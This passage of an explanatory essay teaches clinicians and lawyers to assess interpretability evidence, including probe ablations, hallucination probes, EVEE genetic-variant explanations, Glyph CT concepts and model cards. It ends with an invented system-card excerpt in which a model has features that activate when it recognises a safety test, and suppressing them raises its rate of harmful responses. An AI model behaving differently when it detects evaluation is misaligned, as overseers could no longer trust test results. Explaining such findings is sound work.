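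$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the list of weights scaled to length 1. The original probe now gives every input the same score. Researchers usually conclude that the model needed the information if its answers change, and that it did not if its answers stay the same.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that neither conclusion follows. After removing the direction, he trained a new probe on the altered activations, and it was as accurate as the original in every setting he checked. In one case accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. The activations evidently also held the same information in other directions. For example, a model might store a penicillin allergy in two places, and deleting one copy would not show whether the model depends on that information.

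To fix this, Jiang keeps removing directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then compares the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. This reversed the result. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3% for the random directions. The models were small and the tasks artificial, such as tracking whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a medical model would behave. But retraining the probe after an ablation takes little compute, and any report of a causal result should include it.

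A probe report can also describe a direction as "statistically significant" when the probe is weak and removing the direction doesn't change the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines directions associated with a model abandoning its answer. One direction had a probe score of 0.632, clearly better than its statistical control, yet removing it had no effect on behaviour. Removing another with a score of 0.710 also had no effect, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the share of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that three models are too few to set a cutoff score.

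In steering, researchers instead add a multiple of the direction and check whether the behaviour appears. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a component is necessary on the data tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in that context. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering because a model often holds the same information at several tokens, so removing it from one changes little. However, steering pushes activations outside their normal range, and the model may then do things it would never do in ordinary use.

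Even a clear causal effect may not be the one a user wants. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the true/false probe study described earlier, researchers removed features that both the probe and the model relied on. In a test on 800 statements, the model changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and its accuracy did not improve. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested steering on 1,273 medical exam questions with two open models. Accuracy without steering ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, so a report that credited steering with a gain of two or three points would need to compare results within the same run, as this study did.

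### Two published probes against the list

Several research groups have built probes for hallucinations, which are statements that sound plausible but are false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe for detecting invented names, dates and citations in long answers. The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model and scores each token as the model writes it. The highest score within a name or citation becomes the score for the whole item.

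In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto asked four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether answers to medical exam questions were correct, and trained probes on the activations just before the models replied. They rewrote each question in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial.

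| What a reader needs | Obeso and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A language model with web search; a person agreed on 84% of 50 items | Exam answer keys; a language model rewrote the texts |
| Test population | Long answers to 2,000 factual prompts, plus other sets | 100 exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer |
| Errors at a threshold | Share of hallucinations found at a 10% false positive rate; no PPV | Accuracy and F1 at a cutoff of 0.5; no PPV |
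| Calibration | Not in the main text | Measured, and poor |
| Data from elsewhere | Medical prompts and mathematics problems, with little loss | Three other question sets, with losses on all of them |
| Causal test | None in the main text | None in the main text |

On medical prompts from the HealthBench benchmark, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.87. The best alternative that used only the model's uncertainty about its own words reached 0.65. At a 10% false positive rate, the probe found 65% of the hallucinated items. A reader can't calculate the PPV, the share of flags that are right, without knowing what share of items were hallucinated, but can try some values. If 20% of the names and citations in an answer were invented, about 62% of the flags would be right, and if 5% were invented, about 25% of the flags would be right.

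The labels are the weakest part of the evidence. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and marked it as supported or not, and items with too little information counted as hallucinated. Its labels agreed with a person's on 84% of the 50 items checked, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The team also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them, but it also marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as false.

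The base-rate problem also applies to Claude's labels. If 10% of the items in an ordinary answer were invented, and Claude made mistakes at the same rates, only about 36% of the items it labelled as hallucinated would really be invented. The researchers trained the probe on these labels and scored it against them, so part of what it detects may be items that are true but hard to confirm online, such as an obscure case or a rare syndrome. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that label noise limits both the training and the confidence in the results.

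Their headline AUROC of 0.90 comes from a version in which the team also trained small additions to the model's earlier layers, a technique called LoRA. This makes a better detector, but unlike the linear probe, it changes the activations it reads, so its score is not strictly a finding about the original model. LoRA probes also worked almost as well on text written by other models, with AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. They seem to respond to signs of falsehood in text generally, which is useful in a monitor but is poor evidence that a model had registered its own fabrication.

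The probe's training prompts included landmark court cases and requests for citations, so they are relevant to legal work. But the method targets invented items, and many errors involve real ones. For example, an answer that attributes a rule to the wrong Supreme Court case contains no invented name for the probe to detect. The labels sometimes covered whole phrases when an error had no single location, which helps with some of these errors, but not reliably.

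*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) takes a narrower approach, using separate probes for individual fields of a bibliographic reference. This could suit a lawyer or librarian better, since a flag on one field shows which part to check.

Obeso and colleagues tested a system that stops and declines to answer when the probe's score for a token passes a threshold. When the system reduced hallucinations meaningfully, it also lost about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes are not reliable enough for production use.

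Mishra and colleagues report more of what a hospital would need to know, and their results are less favorable. The mean AUROC was 0.775 on textbook-style questions. It fell by an average of 0.095 in the other three styles, and clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models. The probe also tended to reject correct sentences that contained an explicit negation. Both results are a concern for hospital use because clinical notes are full of phrases like "no chest pain" and "denies fever".

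The 0.775 figure is probably a little high, because the team chose the best layer for each model using the same questions on which it reported the result. The overestimate should be small, since the team also checked other ways of choosing the layer and found that many layers performed about equally well.

AUROC fell more on other exam questions, by 0.12 on one set and by 0.21 on another, where the four probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60, barely above chance. Reformatting the questions to match the training data didn't help. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the exam's wrong answers were written. On 84 questions that patients had posted online, the probes for the two larger models held up reasonably well, at 0.695 and 0.680, while those for the two smaller models fell to 0.606 and 0.542.

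Half of the test answers were wrong by design, so none of the published error rates apply directly to a clinic. A reader can still estimate the probe's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its warnings that are justified. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy and F1 at the 0.5 cutoff were both 0.740. On a balanced test set, this means the probe correctly classified 74% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. If 5% of a model's answers were wrong in practice, about 13% of the probe's warnings would be justified. This estimate assumes that a deployed model's ordinary errors are as easy to detect as the wrong exam answers, which nobody has tested here.

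A hospital shouldn't display the raw score, because it is poorly calibrated. Mishra and colleagues found an average gap of 0.341 between the score and the actual share of correct answers, when researchers usually want less than 0.05. A standard correction reduced the gap to 0.135. The best threshold also varied with writing style, ranging from 0.04 to 1.00 for one model. A threshold that a vendor had set on textbook prose could therefore flag almost everything or almost nothing in a clinical note.

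Mishra and colleagues also asked each model whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". For the two larger models, this worked as well as the probe. Many probe reports could usefully include this comparison, and a hospital considering a probe should ask whether the vendor made it. The researchers state that an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 is not enough for patient-facing safety monitoring.

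### The lack of an agreed format

Probe reports seem to have no agreed format. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its experiments. They point to precedents in other fields, such as MIAME, the minimum information biologists must report about a microarray experiment, and GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence.

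They propose a platform where researchers would develop such guidelines together, and their examples are deliberately general. For probing, the guideline is to follow up with a causal intervention. Other guidelines are to test on held-out data, report negative cases and run the method on scrambled labels. These would cover the last two questions on the list above and part of the second. None of the guidelines in the main text deals with predictive value or calibration, which matter more to clinicians than to other researchers.

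Lan and colleagues also work through an imaginary audit of a study on a model that flags heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The researchers claim to have found the components that make the decision, and the auditors reproduce their main plots. But the auditors then notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the model's scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several of those components have no effect or a negative one, and the central claim fails. The researchers were careful in every other respect. A clinician would have been very unlikely to spot the problem, which is a good reason to have a specialist choose the measures before anyone sees the results.

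Even without a standard, a hospital or law firm can partly evaluate a probe. It can ask the vendor to run the probe on a random sample of its own documents, have its own experts label them without seeing the scores, and report four counts at the proposed threshold: errors caught, errors missed, false alarms, and clean documents not flagged. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV can be calculated from these counts.

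## Putting findings into the expert's own terms

A hospital or law firm that has checked a probe's error rates still has to work out what the probe's output means for a patient or a case. In *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, a talk at a 2025 machine learning workshop, Eric Wong argues that domain experts have largely stayed away from interpretability because the exact meaning of an explanation is often unclear and doesn't match how an expert thinks.

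Wong's abstract cites no survey or usage data for this claim. His examples range from input attributions to the reasoning that language models write out, so the claim applies to features and probes only by analogy. It is still plausible for them, since an orthopaedic surgeon told that feature 2177 has an activation of 0.29 would have no obvious next step.

Wong proposes explanations with mathematical guarantees, which would give each explanation one precise meaning, and benchmarks that measure how well an explanation agrees with expert knowledge. But if a model has found something experts don't know, a correct explanation of it will score badly on these benchmarks. How to translate a finding therefore depends on whether the profession already has a term for it.

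### Genetics, where the words exist

Geneticists have a detailed vocabulary for what can go wrong in a gene. When a child has symptoms of a rare genetic disease, a laboratory sequences the child's DNA, and a counsellor looks up the variants (differences from a reference genome) in a public database called ClinVar. About 2 million of ClinVar's 4.2 million variants are classified as "of uncertain significance", which gives a family no answer.

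The Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE) is a website with predictions for 4.2 million genetic variants and a written explanation of each on request. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and services, developed it with the Mayo Clinic. The fullest description is Goodfire's own account, *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*. *Interpretable variant effect prediction*, a preprint by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues that is still under peer review, summarises the same results.

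EVEE produces an explanation in five steps.

1. *Embeddings.* Evo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on DNA from all domains of life, processes the reference sequence and the same sequence with the variant. Its activations for each sequence are called an embedding.
2. *Pathogenicity probe.* This probe reads the difference between the two embeddings and estimates how likely the variant is to cause disease. It also registers which patterns occur together, which a simple average along the sequence would lose.
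3. *Annotation probes.* Other probes learn to detect things that biologists have already marked on the reference genome. One example is a splice site, where the cell cuts and rejoins its copy of a gene. Others are regulatory elements and the structural domains of proteins.
4. *Disruption profile.* EVEE runs the annotation probes on the variant and records how far each prediction moves.
5. *Written explanation.* A language model receives the disruption profile, the pathogenicity score and background on the gene, and writes a few paragraphs for a geneticist. Goodfire's example page uses Claude Sonnet 4.6.

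In its simplest form, the disruption of annotation $k$ is

$$d_k = p_k(\text{variant}) - p_k(\text{reference})$$

where $p_k$ is the probe's prediction. If a splice-site probe gives 0.95 for the reference and 0.05 for the variant, $d_k$ is −0.90, and a geneticist would read this as a lost splice site. Goodfire calls the annotation probes a translation layer.

The pathogenicity probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar variants that change a single DNA letter, and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it was not trained on. Evo 2's own training data contained no human genetic variation, so the model can't have memorised which variants are harmful.

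But this score comes from variants that experts have already classified. Some of those, such as variants that cut a protein short, are easy because their effect is obvious, and AUROC counts easy comparisons as much as hard ones. The 2 million uncertain variants are probably harder, and nobody can calculate an AUROC for them until someone finds out which ones are harmful.

To evaluate the written explanations, Goodfire chose 154 variants whose ClinVar classifications have strong expert backing. A language model, not a geneticist, scored each explanation for its coverage of the mechanism, biological accuracy and specificity. The explanations averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the writing model had the disruption profile and 2.8 when it had only the variant's metadata.

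The comparison is sensible because the two conditions differ mainly in the evidence from Evo 2. The extra point is harder to interpret because specificity was one of the criteria, and a disruption profile provides specific details whether or not they are right for the variant. A geneticist might score those details lower than a language model did. Answers for well-studied variants are also the most likely to be in a language model's training data, so the scores may not carry over to obscure variants. Neither Goodfire's account nor the preprint's abstract describes a test in which geneticists or clinicians used the explanations. Goodfire asks readers to treat the explanations as hypotheses that need expert review.

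### What fluent prose adds and what it can hide

A full disruption profile is too long to read, since each of the 4,252,870 variants in the dataset behind the *EVEE* website (Pearce and colleagues, 2026) has roughly 4,900 probe outputs. The language model selects a few of these outputs, relates them to what the gene does, and describes them in terms that suggest a next step. For example, a geneticist who reads that a variant probably destroys a splice site can order an RNA test to see whether the patient's cells process the gene differently.

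The selection also introduces error. If only 1% of the outputs were misleadingly large for a given variant, that would still be 49 outputs, and a capable language model could build a convincing story from several of them. A reader wouldn't know how many other outputs were just as large.

Prose also tends to hide differences in strength. Suppose a probe's splice-site prediction falls from 0.95 to 0.05 for one variant and from 0.55 to 0.40 for another. A language model could reasonably write "disrupts a splice site" about both, although the second prediction was uncertain to begin with. EVEE shows the disruption profile on the same page as the text, so a careful geneticist can check one against the other. Checking would be easier if each sentence linked to the probe output behind it and to that probe's error rate.

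Some sentences will not be based on any probe output. In the control condition, a language model given only metadata still scored 2.8 out of 5. Readers can't tell from the wording whether a statement comes from general knowledge about a gene or from Evo 2's activations. Geneticists need to know which it is, because they may already have counted the general knowledge as evidence.

The word "because" needs particular care. EVEE's pathogenicity probe and its annotation probes are separate classifiers trained on Evo 2's embeddings, and the pathogenicity score isn't calculated from the disruption profile. Saying that a variant scored as harmful because it disrupts a splice site is therefore a use claim, which would need a causal test. EVEE's evidence supports only two representation claims, that the embeddings contain information about pathogenicity and that they contain information about splice-site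 disruption.

Evidence from Evo 2 suggests that this distinction matters. In *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, Cho, Kim and Kim measured how far each of 8,008 ClinVar variants shifted the model's activations at every layer. The layer whose shift had the highest AUROC on its own was not the layer that mattered most to a classifier using the shifts from all layers.

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a language model's text contradicts the evidence beside it. Glyph is a Stanford system that finds SAE features in hospital data and lets users question a language model about the results. One user asked for the patient most similar to a given patient. The answer contained a table of five shared features, with the chance that two random patients would share each one at those levels. The text below the table listed three matches as the most distinctive,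 each with a chance below 0.21%: iron deficiency anaemia, low calcium or high neutrophils, and high monocytes or neutrophils. But the table gives 0.43% for the calcium feature and 0.26% for the monocyte feature, and it has no entry for iron deficiency anaemia. The text also doesn't mention the rarest match in the table, diverticulosis, at 0.18%.

The patient codes in the example don't match either, so someone may have edited it for print. The example is only an illustration and doesn't show how often such mistakes occur. Still, a clinician who read only the text, which is the part designed for quick reading, would miss this kind of mistake.

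In another of Glyph's examples, the language model explains a patient's predicted 74.9% risk of chronic kidney disease. The third-largest contribution came from a feature for high haemoglobin, but features for anaemia (low haemoglobin) were also active. Both can be true of one patient, because the laboratory data cover a year. A nephrologist would still want to know about the conflict, but the summary mentions the anaemia, leaves out the high haemoglobin, and concludes that the risk is "vascular, not malignant".

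How clinicians respond to written explanations is a separate question, which experiments with users have to answer.

### Patterns that radiologists don't write down

EVEE can explain variants only in terms geneticists already use because, as Goodfire acknowledges, its annotation probes can find only known mechanisms. If a variant does harm in a way nobody has described, the disruption profile may be nearly flat, or it may show a known annotation that happens to change at the same time. In the latter case, the language model would probably write a fluent explanation of the wrong mechanism.

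*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the general problem with two overlapping sets, what people know and what a machine knows. The paper argues that interpretability research has mostly tried to fit the machine's knowledge into the overlap, with limited success.

Holland and colleagues built Glyph to search outside it. They used the records of 41,628 patients with abdominal CT scans. Three existing models turned the scans, the radiologists' reports and the laboratory results into embeddings, and a separate SAE for each kind of data converted the embeddings into a total of 4,285 features.

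The team then tested whether patients with a higher activation were more likely to receive a given diagnosis one to four years later. For each feature and each of 141 diagnoses, they fitted

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = \alpha + \beta\,\tilde{c}$$

where $Y=1$ means that the patient received the diagnosis and $\tilde{c}$ is the feature's activation in standard deviations. The odds ratio $e^{\beta}$ is the factor by which the odds of the diagnosis rise with each standard deviation.

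This made 604,185 tests, and thousands would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold by chance, so Holland and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of tests. That left 4,463 associations involving 397 features, which they call predictive concepts. About 69% of the associations held in other Stanford patients and 74% at a community hospital.

A language model named each of the 397 concepts by comparing 20 patients in whom the concept was strongly active with 20 in whom it was inactive, then writing a one-sentence description. It used this description to sort 40 new patients, and was told that exactly half belonged in the active group. Holland and colleagues counted a concept as interpretable if the model sorted at least 75% of the patients correctly. That threshold is well above chance, but a concept can pass with ten of the 40 patients in the wrong group.

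Of the concepts from the written reports, 88.6% passed, compared with 52.5% of those from the scans. The language model was given only the reports that accompanied the scans, so the 52.5% measures how often radiologists' written language captures what the CT model represents.

Holland and colleagues say that the reports do not consistently document the remaining image concepts, which could explain why a concept fails the test. A concept could also fail because the feature responds to a mixture of findings, or because the language model poorly described something that the reports do mention.

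Radiologists then looked at scans for some of the failed concepts. Holland and colleagues report that the radiologists could identify a meaning for many of them, but the paper gives no count and describes no blinded procedure, so the claim is hard to assess. The best example is concept I76, which the language model could not describe because the reports contained too little information. The radiologists saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. The concept was associated with later sepsis and bacterial pneumonia, which fits earlier research linking bowel obstruction to infection.

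Radiologists have words for a distended bowel but hadn't used them consistently in these reports. I76 therefore reflects a gap in the records more than in the vocabulary, and a radiologist can fill it by looking at a few scans.

Concept I87 is harder to put into radiologists' terms. It was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other concept, and 52 of those associations remained after Holland and colleagues adjusted for age, smoking and other measured factors. To locate it, they masked small cubes in 15 scans and recorded where masking reduced its activation. The activation depended mainly on the spleen, the liver, the duodenum and the veins around them, but this doesn't match the pattern to a known sign. They call I87 an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern" and raise the possibility that the CT model has learned a sign of disease that radiologists don't recognise.

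A feature associated with 96 diagnoses may also be a marker of general illness. The adjustment covers only what the hospitals recorded, and Holland and colleagues note that its results were sensitive to a threshold they had chosen by inspection. All the patients also had a reason to need an abdominal scan. The name the researchers chose suits this uncertainty, because a radiologist can learn from it where to look and that nobody has identified the pattern.

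### Turning a feature into a measurement

Some findings can be stated without mentioning the model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, also the company's account of its own work, describes how its researchers turned SAE features into a short list of quantities that a laboratory can measure.

Blood contains fragments of DNA from dead cells. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. It then trained a classifier on Pleiades' embeddings to detect Alzheimer's disease from the fragments in a blood sample. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

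Goodfire's researchers first trained probes, which accurately predicted both methylation and fragment length from the embeddings but could not show which of the two the classifier relied on. They then trained an SAE and used gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature affects the output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. This finding would have scored lower on a benchmark that rewarded agreement with expert knowledge.

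They tested the idea without the neural network. For each of 354 regions of the genome, they calculated seven simple statistics of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a certain size, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 statistics selected in at least 90 of them. They used those 11 in a logistic regression, a kind of model that most clinical researchers can read.

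The table gives results on 25 people from a separate cohort.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking could change in a larger cohort. The lower end of the interval for fragment length is 0.56, barely better than guessing. The final classifier scored 0.51 on Parkinson's disease data, a modest sign that it doesn't respond to every degenerative brain disease.

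Once a finding is translated this way, a clinical researcher no longer has to trust the interpretability work. Even if gradient attribution gave a misleading picture of Pleiades, researchers can test whether fragment lengths differ in Alzheimer's disease by sequencing blood samples. The finding was useful because it narrowed a very large number of possible signals down to fragment length, a process Goodfire calls hypothesis triage.

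Describing the signal as fragment length doesn't show whether it comes from the disease. Goodfire states that fragment length may reflect how researchers collected the data. For instance, if a clinic stored blood from patients and healthy volunteers differently, a classifier could learn that difference. Only new samples, collected with this risk in mind, would rule that out.

Goodfire also published a customer story for potential clients, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*. The research post calls the work an early proof of concept. The customer story's heading has no such caution, although the text below it says "if validated" and adds that experimental validation is under way. A neurologist who read only the customer story would not learn that the test cohort had 25 people.

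### Teaching a concept without naming it

Schut and colleagues tried to pass on a model's concepts without words. They studied AlphaZero, a chess program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

For each concept, they searched AlphaZero's activations for a direction $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to constraints that define the concept}$$

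Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$ keeps most entries of $v$ at zero, so the concept involves few activations. The team based the constraints for new concepts on AlphaZero's search through possible continuations, because they were looking for ideas behind a whole plan of play. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then chose chess positions that showed each concept clearly.

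Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, from which readers can work out the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Puzzles solved |
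|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, though one by only a single puzzle.

The paper describes no control group, and the grandmasters may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play on unrelated concepts before solving the same final puzzles would have tested both explanations. With only four players, the experiment is best read as showing that teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts may be possible.

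The players' comments add some support, because they show that players understood individual plans. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's king, and only then moved it back to that square. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and explained what the weakness made possible. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first and two of four afterwards.

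Another player was taught a concept that involved giving up material for space on the board. The player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected it in a similar position afterwards. In other puzzles, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues speculate that familiar strategies influenced the final decision more than the concept did, even for players who had learned it. Similarly, a doctor might recognise a new pattern and still follow the usual rule.

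Clinical trainees also learn from cases, so the method would suit radiology. A teaching set that mixed scans with high I87 activation and similar scans where the feature is inactive could show whether radiologists can learn to see the pattern. Success would be harder to judge than in chess, where a strong program can evaluate a move at once. A radiologist who learned to recognize what activates I87 might not have learned anything true about disease.

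Teaching by example also leaves the learner with nothing to cite. A radiologist can't expect a surgeon to act on a report that says only that a scan looks like the teaching set.

### A familiar word or a new one

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts, so researchers should coin words to communicate them. Some words would teach a machine a precise human concept, and others would give people a name for a machine's concept. A useful new word should be general enough to apply in many contexts and specific enough to convey precise information.

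They tested the idea with two new words, one that controls the length of a language model's answers and one that makes them more varied. The tests are reasonable evidence that a model can learn a new word. But both words are for getting a model to do what a person wants, and length and variety are already familiar ideas. The tests therefore don't show whether a clinician could learn a word for a model's concept that is unfamiliar to them.

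The table compares the forms that a translation can take.

| Form | Example | What an expert can do with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar term | A disrupted splice site in EVEE | Look it up and order a known test | The expert assumes everything the term implies |
| Descriptive phrase | "Severely distended bowel pattern" for I76 | Look for it on a scan | The phrase covers only the most visible part |
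| Measurement | Share of short DNA fragments | Measure it without the model | It may track how the samples were collected |
| Set of examples | Chess puzzles | Learn to recognise it | Each learner may infer a different rule |
| New word or code | I87 | Run the same software on other patients | No colleague or guideline recognises it |

A familiar term is useful because it connects a finding to what the profession already knows, but the wrong term connects it to the wrong knowledge. I87 was most strongly correlated with earlier removal of the gallbladder. If Holland and colleagues had named it "post-surgical change", radiologists would have had good reason to ignore it and would have missed its association with later disease, which persisted when the team analysed patients with and without that surgery separately.

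In law, a familiar word can imply a legal conclusion. Suppose a contract-review model has a feature that activates on terms heavily favouring one party. The label "one-sided terms" describes what the feature responds to. "Unconscionable terms" would sound natural, but it implies a judgment that a court makes, usually after considering how the parties made the contract as well as what it contains.

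A new word avoids these false associations but also lacks the true ones, so a radiologist who reads "I87 elevated" doesn't know whether to call the referring doctor, and no guideline can help. Holland and colleagues released the software that measures I87, so another hospital can still calculate it on its own scans and check whether the reported associations hold, without anyone understanding the pattern. Doctors worked in a similar way with "non-A, non-B hepatitis", a name that only ruled out two known types, until researchers identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989.

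Whether a misleading name is worse than a meaningless code depends on what the reader will do with the finding. A clinician may treat a patient based on a familiar term, so a wrong one can cause direct harm, whereas they will mostly ignore a meaningless code. A researcher looking for new markers can start work with just a code, but a misleading name may lead them to stop searching too early. For both, the safest default is a descriptive phrase with the code attached.

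Before using a familiar term for a feature, a team can look for cases where the two don't match. To test "gallbladder surgery" as a label for I87, the team would count the patients who had the surgery but show no activation, and those who show strong activation but never had the surgery. If either group is large, the term is wrong for this feature, however well it fits the strongest examples.

Keeping the code also lets radiologists correct the name later. If they eventually recognise what I87 is, they can replace "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern" with the proper term, and every earlier measurement will still refer to the same feature. This works only while hospitals use the same SAE and CT model.

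## What model cards and system cards tell a non-specialist

Hospitals and law firms that buy AI tools rarely see feature pages or probe reports. They are more likely to receive a model card. If the tool runs on a large language model, the model's developer may also have published a system card.

### The nine sections of a model card

The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted people choosing between models to compare them on fairness and inclusion as well as the usual performance scores, and they expected developers, regulators and potential users to read the cards. Their two sample cards covered a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic language (described briefly in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*, 2022).

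*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2024) lists the nine sections of the original card. The table shows them filled in for an imaginary model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

| Section | Possible content for the readmission model |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, release date, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Planning follow-up calls for adults; unsuitable for children |
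| Factors | Groups and settings where performance may vary, such as age, sex and type of hospital |
| Metrics | AUROC and sensitivity, with the threshold and the method of calculation |
| Evaluation data | 20,000 discharges from three hospitals in 2024 |
| Training data | 300,000 discharges from one hospital group, 2015 to 2022 |
| Quantitative analyses | The results, overall and for each group |
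| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data in the records, foreseeable harms, steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | No test yet on patients who leave against medical advice |

None of the nine sections covers what the model computes internally. If a causal test showed that the readmission model relied on patients' postcodes, the developer could mention this under ethical considerations or caveats. But nothing in the format would prompt a developer to run such a test, or to describe the control a reader would need to judge the result.

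A model card's focus on performance is sensible for a document meant to help people choose a model, and most of its nine sections would be useful to a purchasing committee. But the card may not show that a model performs well for a bad reason. For example, an X-ray model that recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drain would have excellent results on its model card if the test images came from patients already treated with one.

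### What readers made of the cards

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, interviewed 30 people about this kind of documentation. The first 10 were specialists in machine learning, language processing, AI ethics or auditing. The other 20 were analysts who used machine learning models at work without formal training in the field.

In hour-long sessions, the specialists each thought aloud while reading three documents about a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. One was a standard model card, and another reported how the model performed on different kinds of sentence. The third was a mock-up of an interactive card that would let readers upload their own data, type in test sentences and choose subgroups to examine.

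Crisan and colleagues asked the specialists to judge the documents for themselves and for an analyst without their training. Many of their comments about how well the documents would serve the analyst were discouraging. A senior language researcher compared model cards to the summary of an academic paper. A policy researcher thought the standard card was fantastic for an engineer but was unsure what the engineer's client would need. She or he also warned that even "precision", "recall" and "accuracy" would confuse a lay reader.

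An AI ethics lead said that a nicely formatted card with definitions would still not be very useful unless it also helped readers understand why each item mattered. A doctoral student who worked on auditing said that people without machine learning training "don't necessarily know what they're looking out for". For example, a hospital manager who learns from a glossary what an F1 of 0.70 means may still not think to ask what kind of documents the developer tested the model on.

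These were specialists' guesses about other people, and four of the ten had not been familiar with model cards before the interview. The second round, with the analysts themselves, provides more direct evidence. Crisan and colleagues conclude that careful design and interactivity help analysts find their way around a card, and that plain language, visual cues and warnings make the static parts more accessible. Because the evidence is themes drawn from interviews, it is better at showing where readers struggled than whether a card led anyone to a better decision. The analysts also worked with models as part of their jobs, so a ward doctor or a litigator would probably find the same cards harder.

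Crisan and colleagues also note that a standard card depends on the developer to report accurately. Writing one is laborious, and developers often leave out unintended uses and results for subgroups, which a buyer particularly needs. An interactive card reduces that dependence. A hospital that typed in twenty of its own clinical notes would learn something about the model that the developer had not published, although twenty notes would reveal only frequent errors.

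The model in the experiment was technically three models, because its developers had started with a general language model, made a smaller copy, and trained the copy to classify sentences. Crisan and colleagues were unsure how much a card should include about the earlier versions. A hospital has the same problem when a vendor builds a discharge-summary tool on a general language model. The vendor's model card describes the tool, while the laboratory's system card describes the underlying model and is more likely to include any findings about the model's internals. If the vendor has since trained the model further on medical text, nobody knows without testing whether those findings still hold.

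### Reading an interpretability result in a system card

System cards sometimes include interpretability results, as Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Laboratories publish these results mainly to explain what they know about the safety of a model they are releasing. Hospitals and lawyers have different questions and must work out how much of this information applies to their own.

The following passage is invented, but a result could plausibly take this form.

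> We found features that are active when the model appears to recognise a safety test. When we suppressed them, the rate of harmful responses in simulated conversations rose from 2% to 5%. Our feature labels are approximate, and the effect may differ in real use.

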